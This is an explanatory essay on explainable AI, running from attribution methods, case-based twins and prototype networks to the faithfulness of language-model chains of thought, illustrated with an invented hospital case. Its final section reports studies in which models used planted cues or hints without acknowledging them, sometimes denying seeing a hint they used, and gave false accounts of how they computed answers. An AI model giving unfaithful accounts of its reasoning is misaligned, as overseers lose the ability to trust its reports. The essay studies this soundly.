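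She cannot learn from either pair that correcting doubt or burden alone will not change the output. The table of eight patients shows that the network recommends "try again" whenever there is serious danger, and also whenever there is doubt about a mild treatment. The current patient meets both conditions. If she wants the hospital to leave her alone, she most needs to know that nothing she proves about her understanding will change the output while the record lists serious danger.

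*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can generate the one right counterfactual for someone who wants to contest a decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that a PhD would have got him the job, which is true but gives him nothing to challenge. The paper proposes offering several counterfactuals and letting the person affected ask for them. This would suit the invented patient, who could see all seven alternatives to her own case. But with twenty yes/no features, there would be 190 pairs of changes alone, and she would have to know which ones to try. The paper also acknowledges that the number of queries may be limited and that the answers can create privacy risks.

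A search for changes that reverse the recommendation also misses faults that leave it the same. The network recommends "try again" most strongly for patients who understand their danger and face a burdensome treatment. No counterfactual for the current patient would reveal this, because the recommendation is "try again" in both cases.

### Scrambling the network

Nobody has a complete table to compare an explanation with when the network is a real one. Researchers can still test the explanation by severely damaging the network and checking whether the explanation changes.

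*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. The researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a faithful map should look different.

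Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change however much of the network was randomized. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave mixed results. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, so someone judging the maps by eye would probably have approved them.

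In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. Networks trained on the shuffled labels could memorize more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training data.

A method may fail this test partly because of the images used. If a picture contains only a bird, almost any map will highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran a version of the test on images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp then highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one. Passing either version shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the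 map is right.

A vendor could also deliberately hide a model's bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can disguise a biased model so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output.

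The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients in different ways, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

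Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being broken. In the invented case, danger gets −0.15 from single removal and +0.825 from Shapley values, and both figures are accurate. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such conflicts to how features interact and how each method fills in the absent ones, and it looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. Still, if a bank tells a customer that her bankruptcy counted in her favor because its favorite method gave that result, the explanation is unreliable.

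Tests of faithfulness can conflict as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several that are not equivalent. One removes the top-ranked feature and measures how far the output falls, another keeps only that feature, and a third checks whether the feature scores add up to the output's distance from the baseline. For the invented patient, Shapley values rank doubt first. This ranking looks poor on the first test, because removing doubt lowers her score by only 0.03, but excellent on the second, because keeping only doubt gives 0.98. Shapley values always pass the third test.

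*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP may explain different types of model differently even when they make the same predictions. In the hospital example, a rule that outputs 1 if the patient is in danger or there is doubt about a mild treatment, and 0 otherwise, would match all eight of the network's recommendations. With the all-zero baseline, the rule's attributions are 0.5 each for danger and doubt, whereas the network's give more to doubt. An attribution describes one particular model's numbers, so a hospital that switched vendors could get new "reasons" for identical advice.

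### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

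Suppose a model whose only input is blood pressure gives a score of 2 to a patient with a reading of 150, and the average score over all patients is 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at 1, the difference between the two scores, whether the model's score is rising, falling or flat at 150. With more features, someone can still build two models that behave in opposite ways near this patient, then adjust their scores for very different patients until the attributions match.

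Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviors the model has, for example whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. For any rule the user adopts, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

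A coin flip achieves exactly that, with both at one half. The theorem requires a sufficiently flexible model and inputs that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't strictly cover three yes/no features, but the same kind of false conclusion still occurs with them. For the current patient, burden has a Shapley value of 0 under the all-zero baseline, yet adding it would more than halve her score. The paper cites a published study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

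A mathematical worst case may never occur in a hospital, so the methods were tested on ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. The tests checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at how the model behaves near a given input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance.

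*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution also fails on much simpler functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together. This works well for the invented patient. Danger and doubt together account for the full 1.83, and removing both lowers the score by that amount.

The newest results are better than earlier ones but still weak. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially strengthening or weakening those features. The size of the scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. The scores had no significant relationship with whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

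### Looking for suspects

Most defenders of these methods don't claim that the methods can justify a decision to a patient. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Good evidence supports this modest claim.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of new messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The problem was not apparent from the accuracy figure, but one explanation was enough to make the researchers suspicious. They could then check by counting the word in the data, without relying on LIME's numbers.

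These explanations can also mislead engineers who are debugging a network. Suppose a hospital records each patient's score on a short test of understanding, and people score worse late at night. The hour has no bearing on whether staff should accept a patient's refusal, but a network can use it to correct the test score. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reviews evidence that several popular explanation methods consistently give suppressors importance. An engineer who saw a high score for "hour" might suspect a bias against night admissions and remove the feature, making the network worse. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that attributions alone can't show whether a model is making a helpful correction like this or has learned a bad shortcut. It also reports that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is more than how informative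 it is.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also offers a philosophical defense of these explanations. It separates understanding a model from understanding the thing it models, and uses a case of scientific discovery to argue that imperfect explanations can help with the second. This seems right for a laboratory, where researchers can test a promising lead with an experiment, but a patient usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics in medicine, some of whom call these explanations "fool's gold" because they give only a substitute for understanding.

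Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether any of ten pixels affects a model's output, catching a real effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. The doctor's question usually takes fewer runs. If she has spoken with her patient and no longer doubts that the refusal is informed, she can change d to 0, run the network once and see "try again" with a score of 0.80. She then knows that her conversation made no difference to the recommendation, and she can decide whether it should have.

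## Using past cases to explain a neural network

Doctors are used to comparing patients, so a hospital might show them an earlier case, instead of a list of feature scores, next to the network's output. For the patient in the invented example, the screen could display "try again" beside the file of P1. In P1's case, the danger was the same, the refusal was just as doubtful, and the doctors tried again.

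When a system shows a doctor a past patient's file to explain a neural network's score, the file's value as an explanation depends on how the system selected it. A separate program may have looked it up after the network had finished, either because it resembles the new case or because it supports the score. Alternatively, the network may have computed the score by comparing the new patient with the past one. The doctor could not tell from the screen which of these had happened.

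### A network and its twin

A twin system pairs a neural network with a case-based system that holds the same training cases. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based system finds a past case to explain it. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fitted this description, the earliest from 1999. In one of the 1999 systems, Caruana and colleagues explained a network's predictions of death from pneumonia by retrieving the patients who produced the most similar values in the network's hidden units.

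If the twin calculated similarity using its own feature weights, it could retrieve a patient because of features that the network barely uses. The weights therefore have to come from the network. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) obtained them by fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs for copies of the new case, each with one feature changed. LIME used much the same method eleven years later. Nugent and Cunningham's program then searched for the nearest training case, using the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight.

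Nugent and Cunningham tried the method on a network that predicted blood alcohol levels. For a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The program retrieved the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It also listed the longer time and smaller amount as differences that would each lower the level, which helps explain why his level was below the prediction. For someone who had drunk nothing, it listed the amount as the only important feature, because weight and sex make no difference when there is no alcohol in the blood.

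Nugent and Cunningham judged these explanations convincing but did not test them against another method. The invented network shows how the method can fail. Adding burden to the current patient's treatment lowers her score by 0.48, removing danger raises it by 0.15, and removing doubt lowers it by 0.03. The sizes of these changes become the weights. If the case base held only P1 and a second patient, who had none of the three features and whose refusal the doctors accepted, the twin would pick the second patient as the nearer case. P1 differs from the current patient in burden, a distance of 0.48, while the second patient differs in danger and doubt, a distance of 0.18. The twin would therefore explain "try again" by showing a patient whose doctors did the opposite.

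As before, changing one feature at a time makes danger and doubt look unimportant.

### Testing the weights

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared seven ways of transferring a neural network's weights to a case-based twin. Their method, COLE, compares cases by their features' contributions instead of the feature values. In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so COLE estimates the contributions with an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network to the inputs. It does this for the new case and every training case, then finds the training case with the most similar contributions.

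Kenny and Keane scored each method by using the twin to predict from the nearest cases and counting how often its prediction matched the network's. An agreement of 1 means the predictions always matched.

| Source of the twin's weights | Mean agreement on tabular data |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.911 |
| Local weighted sum, as in Nugent and Cunningham | 0.933 |
| One set of weights for all cases (three methods) | 0.944 to 0.954 |
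| COLE (three attribution methods) | 0.979 to 0.990 |

Most of these figures are averages over seven datasets, though one of the methods with a single set of weights was tested on only four. COLE with DeepLIFT had the best result. On images, its agreement averaged 0.996, compared with 0.849 for a twin that compared the values of the network's units. The gap was widest for the most complex network, where agreement was 0.984 with COLE and DeepLIFT and 0.705 with the other twin.

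The tests favored high agreement in some ways. Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network got wrong. With those cases restored, agreement fell, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Also, when a network chooses among several classes, COLE calculates each case's contributions to the class the network has already predicted, so the twin receives some information about the answer along with the weights. That is acceptable in a program meant only to explain the answer, but it makes near-perfect agreement less impressive.

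COLE does not rescue the invented patient either. Measured from a reference patient with no features, DeepLIFT gives these contributions:

| Patient | Danger | Doubt | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patient | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0 |
| P1 | 1.80 | −1.05 | 0.60 |
| Patient with no features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The straight-line distance from the current patient is 2.26 to P1 and 1.29 to the patient with no features, so COLE also retrieves the wrong case. A doctor would see P1 as almost the same patient with a harder treatment, but the two are far apart in the network's calculations because doubt raises the score for one and lowers it for the other. Two cases are too few for a fair test, and a larger case base would probably contain a better match. Still, the hospital should have the program check that a retrieved case's outcome matches the network's output before showing the case to anyone.

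Anyone using COLE should check which version they have installed. DeepLIFT did best in the 2019 tests, but DEEL's *COLE*, the documentation for a software version of the method, reports that a simpler weighting based on gradients did best in the original paper. That software uses the gradient weighting by default.

### "Even if"

Besides retrieving a similar case with the same outcome, a twin can explain a prediction with a counterfactual or a semi-factual. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a farmer whose program predicts a grass yield of 23 tons. The program could point to a similar week two years earlier that yielded 22.5 tons. If doubling the fertilizer would raise the yield to 28 tons, the program could give that as a counterfactual. If doubling it would still leave the yield at 23 tons, the program could give that as a semi-factual, which describes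 a change that would make no difference.

A semi-factual would show the invented patient what her counterfactuals left out, which is that the output will still be "try again" even if she proves that she understood everything. Her family could then decide whether to collect evidence for the computer or go straight to the ethics committee.

Past cases can also keep counterfactuals realistic. One method that Keane and colleagues review starts from pairs of stored cases that had different outcomes but differ in at most two features. It then changes the same features in the new case, using values that occur in the data. This method is less likely to suggest a college grade average of 8.4, as one search by Wachter and colleagues did. The program still has to run the network on the altered case, because a difference that changed one patient's outcome may not change another's.

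### The most similar case and the most influential one

In Kenny and Keane's best-known example, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieved three training images that were labeled 0 but looked rather like a 6, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, go further and say the network made the mistake because it was trained on zeros like these.

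That explanation may well be right, but finding the zeros doesn't establish it. Someone would have to remove them from the training data, retrain the network and check whether it then classified the digit as a 6. Retraining a large network for every question would be far too slow.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. If a training case counted slightly more during training, the score for a new patient would change at a rate of about

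−(gradient of the score)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training case's error)

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes with each weight in the network. The last term therefore describes how the training case tends to change the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the total error, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for how the other training cases constrain the weights. The first term converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the patient's score.

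A single training step is a cruder measure, but we can calculate it for the invented network. With the same step size as before, a step on P1 raises the current patient's score from 0.83 to 1.08. The ethics committee accepted the refusal of the patient with danger and burden because she understood the danger, and a step on her case lowers the current patient's score from 0.83 to 0.52. P1 differs from the current patient only in burden, while the committee's case differs in both doubt and burden, so P1 is more similar whatever positive weights the hospital gives the features. Yet the committee's case changes the score more, and it does so against the recommendation.

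A doctor who asked for the most influential case might therefore receive the file of someone who resembles her patient less and whose doctors did the opposite. That would confuse her, but it would be useful to an engineer who suspected that a mislabeled case was distorting the network. The engineer would still need to confirm the estimate by retraining, because the formula assumes that training ended at a point of minimum error, which is often untrue for large networks.

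The caption under the case a twin retrieves can truthfully read "this case is like yours", and ideally it would also list the features that make the cases similar. Adding "and that is why the system recommends another attempt" would make a causal claim that the search for similar cases did not test. Kenny and Keane themselves place twins closer to justification than to transparency.

### Arguing for the output

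A program can look for past cases that support a neural network's output, much as a lawyer looks for precedents that support a position. Prakken and Ratsma set out a formal model of this in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* and tested it on three datasets. The model treats a machine-learning system's input data as cases and draws on research into legal argument from precedents.

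For the current patient, the network outputs "try again", and the program cites P1. The other side of the argument has no grounds for distinguishing P1 from this patient's case, because P1 forces the same outcome under Horty's *a fortiori* constraint.

This is a better justification than a twin offers, because it shows that the recommendation follows from a decision the hospital has already made. But it does not explain the output, because the network computed 0.83 from nine numbers without looking up P1's file. If someone deleted that file, the network would give the same output, but the hospital would lose this justification for it.

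The network recommends "try again" most strongly for the patient with danger and burden. The program can again cite P1, though the other side can distinguish it by the doubt. Once the hospital stores the committee's ruling as a precedent, the other side has a much stronger reply, because the ruling concerns a patient with exactly the same features and forces "accept". Unless someone retrains the network, it will keep recommending another attempt, and a program that searched only for supporting cases would keep printing P1 and leave out the ruling.

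### When the precedents point the other way

Oo, Hung and Theeramunkong describe two ways of handling such conflicts in *Justifying convolutional neural network with argumentation for explainability*. A neural network judged the sentiment of a sentence, and a case-based system did so separately by finding a similar sentence. If the two agreed, the similar sentence served as the justification. If they disagreed, the first version used strict rules to choose between them according to how assertive each was. The second version handled conflicts with a formal system of arguments, and also took into account the network's probabilities for all the labels and the next most similar sentences.

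The network alone was right 87.59% of the time, and the two combined versions were right 88.32% and 88.28%. The combined versions found a justification for 69.95% and 74.53% of the network's outputs, respectively. Both were designed to find supporting cases and still found none for at least a quarter of the outputs, but I would not count that as a failure of the design.

Hospital staff would want to know which recommendations have no support in the hospital's own past decisions, but they couldn't identify those recommendations if the program always produced a supporting case.

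Letting past cases override the network also changes their role. When the rules give the similar sentence precedence over the network, that sentence helps produce the output instead of only supporting it. A doctor using such a system would need to know which role the sentence had played.

Some systems use no neural network and instead reach a decision through arguments between past cases. Paulino-Passos's *Monotonicity, Noise-Tolerance, and Explanations in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* illustrates one of them, AA-CBR, with an example from criminal law. The default outcome is acquittal. A past case of homicide that ended in conviction attacks the default, because it is more specific and has the opposite outcome. A past case of homicide in self-defense that ended in acquittal attacks the homicide case in turn. The system excludes past cases with features that the new case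 lacks, such as theft. The default stands only if every case that attacks it has been defeated. The outcome for a new defendant who killed in self-defense is therefore acquittal, but it would be conviction if the case base lacked the earlier self-defense case.

Paulino-Passos notes that it is unclear how to read the nearest cases when their outcomes conflict. Suppose a hospital used AA-CBR with two other invented precedents. In the danger case, the patient had only h and the doctors tried again. In the burden case, the patient had only b and the doctors accepted. A new patient has both features. If the default is "accept", the danger case attacks it, nothing defeats the danger case, and the output is "try again". If the default is "try again", the burden case defeats it in the same way, and the output is "accept". The recommendation therefore depends entirely on the default. A doctor who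 saw only the winning precedent would not suspect that the other precedent conflicted with it, or that a different default would have reversed the recommendation.

Showing cases both for and against the result would help. Bayrak and Bach's *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations* proposes a twin system that presents both. The caption "this case supports the result" then does not mislead the doctor, who can also see what counts against the result. If a precedent forces the opposite outcome, the screen should show that precedent first.

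### Building the comparison into the network

A neural network could produce the h in the invented case. If the patient has an infected wound, for example, a network could estimate from a photograph whether serious harm is likely. A prototype network makes that estimate by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, so the examples are part of the calculation.

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues described in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It works in four steps:

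1. Ordinary image-processing layers turn the photograph into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The network measures the distance d from each patch to each prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the closest patch and converts the distance into a similarity, ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
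4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

Training adjusts the prototypes along with the network's other parameters. It also periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture.

Suppose the wound network has two prototypes, one from a patch of dead tissue and one from a clean, healing edge. The patches in the new photograph that are closest to these prototypes have squared distances of 0.49 and 4, which give similarities of 1.11 and 0.22. If the weights for "serious harm" are 1 and −0.5, the score is 1.11 − 0.11 = 1.00. Without the dead-tissue prototype, the score would be −0.11. The picture of dead tissue on the doctor's screen therefore contributed to the network's score, unlike P1's file.

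An earlier design by Li and colleagues used prototypes of whole images and needed an extra network to turn the prototypes back into pictures. According to Kenny and Keane, it worked well on handwritten digits but reportedly failed on more complex photographs. They called both designs promising but found that they were hard to train, were less accurate than standard networks, and had extra settings to choose, such as the number of prototypes.

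### Similar to whom?

A doctor can compare the prototype's picture with a new patch by eye, but the network measures the distance between lists of numbers, which may not match the likeness she sees. Suppose two numbers describe each patch. The first is 0 for healthy tissue and 0.7 for dead tissue, and the second is 0 in bright light and 2 in shadow. The dead-tissue prototype came from a photograph taken in shadow, so its numbers are 0.7 and 2. Healthy tissue in shadow is then 0.7 away from the prototype, while dead tissue in bright light is 2 away, so the network rates the healthy tissue as more similar.

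| Patch in the new photograph | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue in shadow | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| Dead tissue in bright light | 4 | 0.22 |

The healthy patch is the better match. In the earlier calculation, the similarity of 1.11 could have come from a shadow across healthy skin. The doctor would then have seen a box around that patch next to a picture of dead tissue. She might notice the mismatch, but if the patch contained some damaged tissue, she would probably assume the damage had matched.

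Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that trained prototype networks can match image parts that look different to people. By adding noise too faint for people to notice, they could make a prototype match a visibly different part of a bird. Compressing an image could also change how similar the network rated it to the prototypes, even though the image looked much the same to a person.

Designers have tried to bring the two kinds of similarity closer together. Barnett and colleagues (2021) built a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms and trained it with doctors' markings of the relevant areas. This discourages matches in the wrong part of the image, although a match in the right place can still depend on the wrong property. PIP-Net (Nauta and colleagues, 2023) trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image and rewards the network for assigning the same prototypes to both.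 If the alterations include changes in brightness, a shadow should matter less, but the training can only cover changes that someone thought to include.

Unlike a twin system or a program that argues from precedents, a prototype network can truthfully carry the caption "This comparison produced the result." "Your wound contains the same dead tissue" is a stronger claim, and the distance between two lists of numbers doesn't establish it. The doctor can test that claim by photographing the wound again under a bright lamp and running the network on the new picture. If the similarity score falls sharply, the network was matching a shadow in the first picture.

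## Language models that state reasons in words

MYCIN and Truth-Teller printed their reasons in English sentences built from records of their own steps. A large language model, the type of neural network on which Delphi was built, instead writes by predicting one word, or part of a word, after another. If the hospital gave it the invented patient's file, it might output "try again" with a paragraph about the danger to her, the doubt about her refusal and the precedent of P1. The same weights would produce both the recommendation and the paragraph, but nothing in the design ensures that the paragraph describes how the network arrived at the recommendation.

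The paragraph may still be a good justification, but the doctor can't tell from reading it whether danger or doubt affected the output.

### Before the answer and after it

If the model writes "try again" before its reasons, the reasons can't have affected the recommendation. They could still describe the calculation correctly, but only if the network can put that calculation into words.

If a model writes its reasons first, they become part of its input when it writes the recommendation, so they can affect what it recommends. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before the final answer, which may contain a shorter rationale of its own. But the chain of thought may not change the recommendation. Once the model has processed the file, the network's internal values might already favor "try again" so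 strongly that the model would recommend it whatever the chain of thought contained.

### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness is to add a cue to the input and, if the output changes, check whether the stated reasons mention the cue. In the invented case, the hospital runs the model on the patient's file and gets "try again". It then adds one line, "The head of the ward thinks we should accept the refusal", and runs the model again. Suppose the output changes to "accept", and the chain of thought contains only the argument that adults have a right to refuse treatment. That argument is reasonable, but it omits the line that changed the recommendation.

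Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the worked examples so that the answers followed a pattern. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

Today's reasoning models are newer than those models and do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a 2025 comparison, found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other language models. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic still found low rates that year when they planted six types of cue in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out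 the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit the cues more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that some reasoning models have written that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. He counted a cue as influential only if the model changed its answer to the wrong option that the cue suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size did not predict it well.

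Young scored the results in two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models.

| Planted cue | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
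|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor's opinion depended heavily on the scoring. The models nearly always mentioned the opinion, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not judge that the reasoning relied on it. A model can mention the head of the ward's view in passing and then present the conclusion as its own. Young had no human-labeled sample to settle which scorer was right. DeepSeek-R1's rate in his test was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported, probably in part because his cues were more explicit.

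The doctor may never see the chain of thought. A rougher keyword count found words related to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the questions told the models to select one option, and a short answer has no obvious place for a list of influences. Either way, a hospital that displays only the final answer would show its staff the less informative text.

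### Carrying the one

A cue test can reveal an omission, but it can't show what the network did instead. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the features for pre-eclampsia, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path through the network approximates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

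Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such guidance. Its training rewarded the right total and the usual explanation, but never required the explanation to describe how the model reached the total.

The answer about carrying the 1 is a valid justification, because the school method does prove that the sum is 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model got that sum. This does little harm in arithmetic, where anyone can check the total. A model that has learned from ethicists' articles could similarly give a sound argument for trying again when its recommendation actually came from something irrelevant in the file, such as the interpreter's name. The doctor would have no similarly easy way to check the recommendation.

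The same research also found a case in which the chain of thought was accurate. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the corresponding features were active inside the network. Asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The method captures little of the model's computation, so finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a person a few hours, and a patient's file is much longer.

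### What the network can put into words

A network seems able to report some of its internal states but not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the states a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal values tends to make that word more likely to appear later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. Only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's internal values.

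The researchers then edited the patterns. They asked a model to pick a sport silently and then name it. The model was about to answer "soccer", but when they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, it answered "rugby". This shows that the model's report of its choice comes from these patterns. Other edits showed that the model also uses them to work out answers. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

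Routine processing mostly does not use the patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered "Victor Hugo". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model used separate information to report the language and to keep writing in it.

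This could explain the addition example, if the two parallel paths run outside the reportable patterns and the model fills the gap by describing a textbook method. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make that connection in an invited commentary on the work (2026), and compare the model's explanation with the fictitious accounts people give of their own choices. They caution that the evidence for the parallel is still insufficient.

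For the invented patient, these findings give some reason to trust a report about a recommendation that took several steps, since the report and the recommendation may draw on the same patterns. A report deserves less trust if the network produced the recommendation by routine, having processed thousands of similar vignettes. The doctor doesn't know which kind she has. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will use the patterns, and their method lists active concepts without showing how they fit together. If the doctor saw a readout of "danger", "doubt" and "accept", she could not tell whether the danger counted for or against accepting. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

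### When the answer depends on the text

The argument for treating a chain of thought as an explanation is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing. Suppose the hospital gives the model forty pages of notes and asks how often staff have already tried to persuade the patient, whether her reasons changed, and whether anyone corrected her mistakes. If the network can't hold all of this in its internal values, it has to write down partial results and use them later. The text then has to contain much of what the answer depends on. In the cue tests, by contrast, a model can copy a professor's answer without any written working, so the cue can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

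One can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether Claude models changed their answers. The effect varied substantially from task to task, as one would expect from the argument, but this doesn't show that the written reasoning is most accurate where the model depends on it most.

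Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied a similar test to chains of thought that had failed the cue test. They worked mainly with three fairly small models, whose chains of thought left out the cue at least 80% of the time. In many settings, replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. So a chain of thought that leaves out the cue can still help produce the answer. They conclude that it may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short paragraph can list everything that went on in the network.

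They support this by generating many explanations for the same question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. With cues in hidden data or in the marking of the answers, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance that one would mention the cue. Even the 90% figure is less reassuring for a doctor, who reads only one explanation, because 16 independent explanations would reach about 90% if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor.

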